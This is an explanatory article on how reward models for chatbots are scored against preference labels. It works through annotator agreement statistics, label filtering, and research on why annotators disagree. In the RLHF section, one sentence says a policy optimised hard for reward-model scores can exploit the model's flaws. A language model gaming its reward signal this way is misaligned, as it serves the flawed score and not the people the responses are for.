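# Annotator disagreement and what accuracy means on reward-model benchmarks

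## How is a reward model scored, and where does the "correct" answer come from?

A reward model is a model, usually a modified large language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and they use benchmarks to compare reward models. A typical benchmark is a fixed set of comparisons between responses, each with a label marking the better one. A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons on which its scores agree with the label. Measuring accuracy this way assumes that one response really is better, but for many everyday requests people disagree about which one that is.

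One such request is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" It comes from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used to study why annotators (the people who judge responses for a dataset) disagree. One response is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and mainly says that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. The list might help someone with no idea where to start, but someone who wanted a quick opinion might stop reading halfway through.

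A preference pair is a prompt with two responses to compare. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair, and they could also call a tie or mark their favourite as only slightly better. Suppose three of them pick the short necklace answer and one picks the long one. The usual next step, as Zhang and colleagues note, is to take the majority vote. The record then holds the prompt, a "chosen" response (the short one) and a "rejected" response (the long one). It doesn't show that one annotator disagreed, so it has the same form as the record of a pair on which all four agreed.

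Suppose a reward model scores the long answer 2.4 and the short one 1.3. Its ranking contradicts the label, so the pair counts as a miss, with the same weight as a miss on a pair where one response is a working program and the other crashes.

Annotators' judgements lose detail even before anyone counts votes. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert describes the scales annotators use, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces a choice. Nearly everyone who trains on such data then reduces each judgement to chosen and rejected, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label.

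### What the scores are for

The policy is the language model that developers train or select using a reward model's scores. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation, the response as the action, and the policy as the probability that the language model assigns to each possible response.

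The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good responses written by people. They then collect comparisons between the model's responses and train a reward model on them. Last, they adjust the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to make responses with high reward-model scores more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy strongly optimized for its scores can exploit the flaws.

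Scores can also steer a policy without further training. In best-of-N sampling, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses as one of its tests, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the final answer. With either method, a quirk in the scores carries over to the chatbot's answers. If a reward model consistently scores answers like the 356-word one above answers like the 53-word one, users will get long answers, even those who would have voted for the short one.

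Liu and colleagues give two reasons for asking people to compare responses rather than write ideal ones. Choosing between two responses is often much easier, and qualities such as tone or creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct example. Lambert similarly notes that developers turn to preferences where no right answer exists, while other kinds of training can rely on a mathematical answer or a passing test. Reward models are therefore most useful on questions where the label is most open to dispute.

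### From comparisons to scores

Annotators supply choices, while a reward model has to produce numbers. The usual link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. If A is the long necklace answer, with a score of 2.4, and B is the short one, with 1.3, then r_B − r_A is −1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability that A wins is 1/1.33, or about 0.75. The scores imply that the long answer would win three comparisons out of four, but it won one out of four in the invented vote. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%.

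Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that a shift that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The raw score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality, and an answer that scores 2.4 on the necklace question may be better or worse than one that scores 2.4 on a question about tax. For this reason, the same text recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons outside its training data, its calibration (whether events it gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time) and the behaviour of the systems that use it.

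Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). With the necklace scores above, if the short answer was chosen, that probability is 0.25 and the penalty is about 1.39. If the long answer was chosen, the penalty is about 0.29.

The effect of training depends on how developers treat the dissenting vote. If they train on all four votes separately, the average penalty for this pair is lowest when the short answer leads by log 3, or about 1.1 points. That lead corresponds to a probability of 75%, which matches the vote. If they train on the majority label alone, the penalty keeps falling as the lead grows, so the label by itself pushes the model towards certainty even though a quarter of the annotators disagreed.

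### Counting hits

Benchmark accuracy is a cruder measure than the formula because it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) count a win whenever the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, and they report accuracy as the percentage of wins. A model that puts the chosen response ahead by a hundredth of a point gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by five points, and a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one. Random scores would produce an accuracy of 50%.

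Some benchmarks offer more than two responses. Malik and colleagues mostly use one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest. Random scoring would be right 25% of the time with four responses, compared with 50% with two. An accuracy of 75% is therefore two thirds of the way from chance to perfect with four responses, but only halfway with two.

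Pairwise accuracy does not determine accuracy on a four-way test, where a reward model must rank the correct response above all three incorrect ones. A model might rank the correct response above each incorrect one on 75% of prompts. If its errors against all three fall on the same prompts, it also scores 75% on the four-way test. If they fall on different prompts, so that each prompt has at most one error, it scores 25%, no better than chance.

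### Three sources of labels

All this arithmetic starts from a label, which in the simplest case comes from one person. A user types a question, sees two responses side by side and votes for one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used votes of this kind as labels for the human-preference half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The voter is often the person who asked the question, and so knows what it was for, but a different voter might have chosen differently. If the one annotator who liked the long necklace answer had been the only voter, the label would have favored that answer, and the reward model's choice would have been scored as correct instead of wrong.

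Frick and colleagues argue that a large number of votes from many people reduces the noise in individual labels. A larger sample does make the overall accuracy figure more precise, but it doesn't make any single label more reliable, and adding more pairs doesn't remove the misses caused by unusual votes from the total.

A second method is to ask several people about the same pair and record the majority choice as the label. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) did this with three annotators per pair. A majority label varies less than a single vote. Suppose 75% of a population prefers the short necklace answer. One person drawn at random will pick the long answer 25% of the time. With three people drawn at random, the long answer wins the majority with probability 0.25³ + 3 × 0.25² × 0.75, or about 16%. The gain shrinks as opinion gets closer to an even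 split. If the population divides 55 to 45, one person picks the less popular answer 45% of the time, and a majority of three still does so about 43% of the time. Even when the majority label matches the population's preference, it records only what most people preferred and is not evidence that the others made a mistake.

The third source is checkable facts. A program can run code against tests, or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, without an annotator's opinion. Lambert and colleagues introduced the benchmark RewardBench, whose code comparisons pair correct code with buggy code. They hold that when one answer is better for a factual or otherwise clear reason, a good reward model will choose it 100% of the time. That standard is fair for code, because an annotator who preferred the buggy version would be wrong, and nobody would want the reward model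 to make allowance for the mistake.

Tests give clear labels but cover fewer prompts, since no test can settle whether a gift-giver needs 53 words or 356. Using them to measure human preference also requires an assumption. Frick and colleagues, who use automatic checks for the other half of their benchmark, explicitly assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Ordinary annotators may not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If a confident wrong answer is paired with a hesitant right one, a vote and a test could produce opposite labels, and the same reward model would be right on one benchmark and wrong on another. The textbook treats labels in a mathematical dataset as ground truth, and preference labels as judgements that people make under particular instructions,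 in a particular culture and often in a hurry.

Benchmarks regularly use all three sources. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists 13 benchmarks and where their labels come from. Five rely at least partly on checkable correctness, four on majority votes and two on individual annotators' votes, with one benchmark using both checkable correctness and individual votes. The remaining three use other means, such as another language model's verdict or the number of upvotes on a social media reply. "Accuracy" can therefore mean quite different things on two benchmarks.

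### What does 75% mean?

Scores of about 75% are common in practice. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on methods for evaluating language models, checks two reward models against human votes on pairs of responses, excluding ties. The better of the two matched the human choice on 74.2% of 376 general prompts and 87.5% of 120 mathematics prompts. The model may be weaker on general questions than on mathematics, but people may also agree more readily about a mathematical solution than about gift advice, which alone could produce a gap of this kind.

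The accuracy figure counts all 97 misses on the general prompts equally. Some may be plain errors, where almost anyone would have agreed with the human voter. Others may resemble the necklace question, where a different voter could easily have reversed the label.

What a reward model's accuracy means depends partly on how often people disagree about the labels. A model tested on pairs where everyone agrees scores 75% if it ranks a quarter of them wrongly. A model tested on pairs where people split three to one, each labeled by one randomly chosen person, also has an expected accuracy of 75% if it always scores the more popular response higher. Better training might fix the first model's errors, but no model could have a higher expected accuracy than the second on the same pairs using only the prompts and responses.

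## How often do people agree on which response is better?

Researchers measure disagreement by asking several people to judge the same pair of responses and counting how often two annotators give the same judgement. This share is called raw agreement. In the invented three-to-one vote on the necklace question, there are six ways to pick two of the four annotators. In three of them, both people chose the short answer, and in the other three they chose differently, so raw agreement is 50%, even though the short answer won 75% of the votes.

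Like accuracy, raw agreement has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, annotators picked the best of four texts. When the texts were summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 46% of the time. That is 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, as is 64% agreement with two options.

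### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, does the same calculation but takes each annotator's habits into account:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator chose each option at the same overall rate but ignored which pair they were judging. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

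Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and ties are not allowed:

| | Annotator 2 picks longer | Annotator 2 picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks longer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Annotator 1 picks shorter | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 48 + 25 = 73 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.73. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the longer response 0.60 × 0.63 = 37.8% of the time and the shorter one 0.40 × 0.37 = 14.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 52.6%. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.526)/(1 − 0.526), or about 0.43. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes values from 0.43 to 0.48 as moderate.

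The same 73% can give a much lower kappa. If both annotators picked the longer response 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and kappa would be 0.16. Kappa also depends on how researchers record the choices. If they showed the responses in random order and recorded the same choices as "first" or "second" instead of "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.46. Small differences in kappa between datasets therefore deserve little attention.

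Many datasets use graded scales, on which some disagreements are worse than others. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a one-step difference has a weight of 1 and a difference between the two ends has a weight of 16. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed total weight to the total expected by chance.

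Cohen's kappa compares two annotators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them and allows for missing judgements. It is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement between judgements of the same pair and D_e is the disagreement between judgements drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the table above, D_o is 0.27. Of the 200 judgements, 123 favour the longer response and 77 favour the shorter, so two drawn at random differ about 47.6% of the time. D_e is therefore about 0.476, and alpha is also about 0.43. A negative alpha means that people disagree about the same pair more often than randomly drawn judgements do.

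### The early figures

The 73% in the worked example is typical of the papers that established RLHF for language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers and hired annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to a much wider range of prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. The last figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots.

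| Data | Who was compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, training data | Annotator with annotator | 72% |
| OpenAI summaries, training data | Annotator with researcher | 73% |
| OpenAI summaries, one model's output | Annotator with researcher | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries, one model's output | Researcher with researcher | 73% |
| InstructGPT, annotators who produced training data | Annotator with annotator | 72.6% |
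| InstructGPT, a separate group | Annotator with annotator | 77.3% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Crowdworker with researcher | about 63% |
| MT-Bench, first question, ties included | Expert with expert | 63% |
| MT-Bench, first question, ties excluded | Expert with expert | 81% |

How often annotators agree with researchers depends partly on how the annotators were trained and selected. In the summarisation project, OpenAI showed new annotators which summaries the researchers had chosen and why, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, annotators agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (77% against 73%, a difference within the margin of error). Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not filter them by agreement. The resulting agreement between crowdworkers and researchers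 was 63%, which the researchers called poor. Two crowdworkers may have agreed with each other more or less often than that.

Screening annotators doesn't always raise agreement. The InstructGPT annotators who produced training data had passed a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful content. A separate group of annotators who had taken no such test agreed with each other more often.

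### Datasets with several judgements per pair

Most early projects collected one judgement per pair and measured agreement on a small shared sample. Newer datasets keep several judgements of every pair, which shows how often and how strongly people disagree.

The research institute Ai2 built the MultiPref dataset with annotators from Prolific, an online recruitment platform (Miranda, 2024, *Hybrid preferences*). According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has two judgements from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, from a total pool of 227 people. In the part of the data used for that paper, about 26% of judgements were ties.

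Zhang and colleagues calculated a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, well below the 0.43 in the worked example. They also found that about 39% of the pairs had "diverging preferences", where annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one response while another strongly preferred the other.

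For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States to rate individual responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Three people rated each response at first, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. The published dataset left out many of these ratings, but Zhang and colleagues obtained them all and calculated preferences by subtracting one response's rating from the other's. They found a weighted kappa of 0.389, with diverging preferences on 24% of about 12,000 pairs. On 15% of pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

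People agreed more on HelpSteer2 than on MultiPref by both overall measures, but the 24% and 39% are not directly comparable because the more people judge a pair, the more likely at least one is to dissent. If 80% of a population prefers one response, three randomly chosen people will not all agree 48% of the time, four people 59% of the time, and 25 people almost always.

A few votes also give only a rough estimate of the preference split, the share of a population that prefers one response to the other. When opinion is evenly divided, the typical error is 25 percentage points with four votes and 10 points with 25 votes. Researchers need more votes to tell reliably whether a dissenting vote comes from a lone dissenter or from a contested pair, where a substantial share of people prefers each response.

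In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements of each of 500 pairs of responses, or 12,500 judgements in total, for part of their dataset, Infinity-Chat. They took 50 real chatbot requests with no single correct answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and chose ten pairs of responses to each. Annotators could express strong or weak preferences.

Jiang and colleagues measure the spread of the votes with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same judgement and highest when the votes divide evenly among all the options. Most Infinity-Chat pairs had entropy towards the high end, and on some the votes were spread almost evenly over the whole scale. Entropy can be high even when annotators agree on which response is better. If half of them call a response slightly better and the other half call it much better, the entropy is the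 same as for an even split between two responses.

A second measure in the same paper avoids this problem by ignoring strength of preference. It counts each tie as half a vote for each response, and defines disagreement as the less popular response's share of the vote. If 13 people prefer the first response, 8 prefer the second and 4 call a tie, disagreement is (8 + 2)/25, or 40%.

### How the procedure changes the figure

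How ties are counted can change raw agreement by almost 20 points. On the first MT-Bench question, two experts agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option, and 81% of the time on the comparisons where neither called a tie. According to the published counts, about 454 of all 721 comparisons matched, as did about 388 of the 479 without a tie vote. The experts therefore chose opposite responses in about 91 comparisons. In about 176 others, two thirds of all the disagreements, one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie.

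Leaving out ties raises agreement even after correcting for chance, from about 0.45 to 0.62 on kappa's scale, because it removes many of the pairs that people find hard to choose between. A form with no tie option would keep those pairs and make people choose. If everyone who called a tie had chosen at random instead, the experts would have agreed about 71% of the time. The same opinions can therefore produce an agreement rate of 63% with ties counted, 81% with ties left out, or about 71% with random choices in place of ties.

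Dsouza and Kovatchev saw a similar effect among 33 people recruited through a graduate computer science course. Two people judged each of 720 response pairs from Anthropic's data. They gave exactly the same answer (first, second or no preference) 59% of the time. When "no preference" counted as compatible with either choice, agreement rose to 81%. Weighted kappa was 0.40.

Adding a graded scale made little difference to agreement in the same experiment. Weighted kappa was 0.43 when annotators also marked how much better their choice was, and 0.38 when they rated each response separately and the preference was worked out from the ratings. But how far two annotators disagreed on a pair under one format correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with how far they disagreed under the other. A list of contested pairs may therefore depend on how researchers asked the question.

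People can agree more often when they are asked narrower questions. In an experiment for *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. Others, who judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, choosing an overall winner requires weighing the two qualities, and people can weigh them differently.

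#### Discarding disagreement

Agreement rises most when researchers remove judgements after collecting them. When Wang, Dong and colleagues began collecting ratings for HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, their vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and they kept only the three closest ratings of each response. They then removed prompts where the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response differed by more than two points, about 10% of the data, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

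Some of that increase probably reflects better work, since clearer instructions and quality checks can prevent mistakes. But keeping only the ratings closest to each other raises agreement even if the discarded ones weren't mistaken, and Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of individual preference. Their 0.791 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found for the unfiltered data. The 0.791 is for ratings of single responses, while the 0.389 is for differences between two ratings, which combine the inconsistencies in both.

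HelpSteer3-Preference, a successor with 40,476 pairs, has an even higher weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to judge each pair on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart.

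Suppose five people rate a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest judgements are 1, 2 and 2, so the pair stays in the dataset as a unanimous preference for the second response, although two of the five people preferred the first. The kappa of 0.890 measures agreement among the judgements that were kept, not how often two people agreed before the selection.

Dsouza and Kovatchev raised their kappa from 0.40 to 0.64 by removing only the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement. A higher kappa does not necessarily mean better training data. In OpenAI's summarisation project, filtering the data generally made reward models less accurate, and it was better to include labels in which annotators had little confidence than to leave them out.

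#### Talking it over

Annotators can also resolve disagreements before the benchmark records a label. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long research reports written by AI systems. Three annotators, each with a PhD or working towards one, independently ranked the reports on each topic and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to about 85%. Liu, Zhong and colleagues discarded the items on which the annotators still disagreed, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages and none might be a clear winner.

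The 63% agreement is more impressive than it would be for a choice between two responses, because just over half of the items in the final benchmark have three or four reports to rank. If agreement means giving exactly the same ranking, two people ranking at random would agree on only about 32% of the final items. The reports were also hard to tell apart, since the benchmark pairs reports of similar length and limits the gap between their quality scores.

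OpenAI's researchers saw a similar rise with summaries. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal a factual error that one person missed or lead someone to give way on a matter of taste, and readers can't tell from the agreed label which happened. The agreement rate before discussion better predicts whether two users reading alone would prefer the same response.

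### Do people agree more when an answer can be checked?

These datasets offer little direct evidence on whether people agree more about mathematics than about gift advice. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa is 0.897 for code, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.896 for general requests. These similar values are weak evidence that people agree equally across categories, because filtering removed the pairs with the most disagreement from each one. The categories also had different annotators, and software engineers judged the code.

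The first ratings for HelpSteer2 came before most of that kind of filtering. Annotators agreed only slightly more about correctness (a kappa of 0.472) than about overall helpfulness (0.465). In the finished dataset, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so people who disagreed about whether a response was correct probably often disagreed about whether it was helpful too. Agreement about coherence was much lower, at 0.169. This may be partly because nearly all the responses were coherent. When most ratings are close to the top of the scale, chance agreement is high and a few differences lower kappa a great deal.

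A checkable answer increases agreement only if annotators check it. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Wang, Zeng and colleagues encouraged their annotators to search the internet, which makes agreement on factual questions more likely to reflect the facts.

The difference in quality between two responses may affect agreement as much as the subject does. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers ranged from 65% to 80% within a single task, in which the hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model and the easiest were between a model's summary and one written by a person. In Infinity-Chat, where votes were widely spread, the requests were open-ended and the paired responses were often similar in quality, so either could explain the disagreement. Separating the two effects would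 require the same annotators to judge both open-ended and other requests, with equally large differences in quality between the responses and no filtering of the results.

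## Why do people disagree: mistakes, tastes, or no settled preference?

Two annotators may give different answers because one of them misread a response, because they want different things from a chatbot, or because neither had much of a preference. An agreement rate does not distinguish between these causes.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged, starting with 100 from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2. They arrived at ten causes of disagreement in four classes.

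| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
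| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, garbled output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The necklace question is their example of verbosity. Their example of an underspecified prompt is a request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response describes itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other prints the command line that a real server would show. Both are reasonable readings. An example of a safety disagreement is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejects the idea and the other lists some methods.

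The percentages in each column add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. For example, when one answer is long and heavily formatted and the other is short and plain, people may disagree over both length and formatting.

To check the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical lists of causes counted as a match, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping lists, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. So even people who had helped design the categories often disagreed about why annotators had disagreed. The samples were also small, with at most 150 pairs per dataset, so a frequency of 20% could easily be 14% or 26% in the full data.

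Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. But their table has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. The "errors" it lists are errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a coder could find a plausible cause even for a random click. The coders also looked only at pairs with diverging preferences, so we don't know how often the same differences appear in pairs on which everyone agreed. The taxonomy is good evidence of what people could reasonably disagree about, but weaker evidence that the annotators had firm views.

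### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations are not preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of research into how people answer survey questions and make choices.

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Researchers can test for a non-attitude by asking the same question again later.

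A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. People choose differently after reading "90% survival rate" than after reading "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher score. Similarly, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), rating chatbot responses side by side and rating them separately gave inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. Asking for the same judgement in different words tests whether a preference is constructed.

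Annotators may also understand the question differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same people again won't reveal this, because each person can apply their own meaning consistently. Researchers can interview annotators about how they read the instructions, or test statistically whether groups interpret the same item differently.

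#### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of prompts. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers found cases in which one person had rated two very similar items, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 PRISM cases (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms cases (35.7%). An appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of 43,933 cases, and the researchers don't reconcile the two figures.

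These rates are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM cases had both an identical prompt and an identical response. In the others, the person may have been reacting to a difference in the text.

The PluriHarms sample is smaller than it looks, since all 673 cases come from 100 people rating seven pairs of prompts. One researcher decided whether the two prompts in each pair meant the same thing and, if not, which was more harmful. In four pairs, the prompts differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the other asks what personal details the school keeps about students. By the paper's own classification, people rated the more harmful prompt higher, as expected, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

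The three pairs with equivalent prompts are a better test. A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to the same request worded differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same prompt and response from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement problems such as inattention, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive.

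The researchers classified the cases partly by whether they could imagine having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people repeat a judgement. A change in score doesn't always mean a change in choice, either. Someone who gives a greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

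### Does the same person choose the same response twice?

Asking the same people again can distinguish stable tastes from passing inconsistency, which look the same if each person votes only once. Suppose 75% of votes favour the short necklace answer. If a quarter of people always prefer the long one, two different people will agree 62.5% of the time, but each person will always repeat their own earlier choice. If everyone chooses the long answer at random a quarter of the time, two different people will still agree 62.5% of the time, but each person will repeat their own earlier choice only 62.5% of the time.

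Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the general idea as a sum:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the item's true label. The other terms are errors from the item's difficulty or ambiguity (β_j), the annotator's lasting tendencies (ρ_i), and temporary conditions such as tiredness (σ_ijt). For subjective tasks, a second version of the model allows the true label to differ between people. Most preference datasets record only one judgement per person for each pair, which makes it hard to separate a lasting personal preference from a temporary slip.

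#### Evidence from repeated judgements

The machine translation study *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) asked 14 university students to compare pairs of translations, and showed them 100 of the 400 pairs twice. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24 between students and averaged 0.51 between a student's first and second judgements.

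The two figures would have been about equal if the students had disagreed only because of random slips, and the second would have been close to 1 if they had disagreed only because of stable tastes. Very roughly, a quarter of the variation in their choices was common to all the students, another quarter came from stable differences between them, and the other half changed from one occasion to the next. Removing erratic raters reduced disagreement but still left much of it, since the five most consistent students had an alpha of 0.73 with their own earlier judgements and only 0.39 with each other.

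The most direct evidence on chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer answers that use stored information about them. Ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

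These people were judging answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so they presumably knew what they wanted. Some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to "about the same" rather than to the opposite preference. The sample is also small enough that the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Still, 68% is within the range of agreement between different people in the early RLHF studies, which suggests that some of the disagreement in those studies came from individuals being inconsistent in their own judgments.

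Larger samples are available for moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in each of three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a choice involved more trade-offs. At 20%, a person would give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time, which matches the rate in the chatbot study.

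Not every change in the kidney study was a mistake. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others seemed to change their decisions at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection but ignore those caused by fatigue or distraction. A record of choices alone doesn't show what caused a change.

People may answer more consistently when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay. In 24 repeated judgements of overall similarity, they gave the same rating 16 times and never changed it by more than one point.

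#### Failing to notice a switched choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their choice. Fifty people chose between two chatbot responses and then explained their decision. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to detect the switch in 91% of these trials. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the switch, they praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet.

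Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences while answering. But Wu didn't ask them to choose a second time. People who forget which response they chose, or who notice the switch and don't object, might still choose the same response again. Some annotators' explanations even matched their original choice instead of the response on the screen.

### What should be done about each cause?

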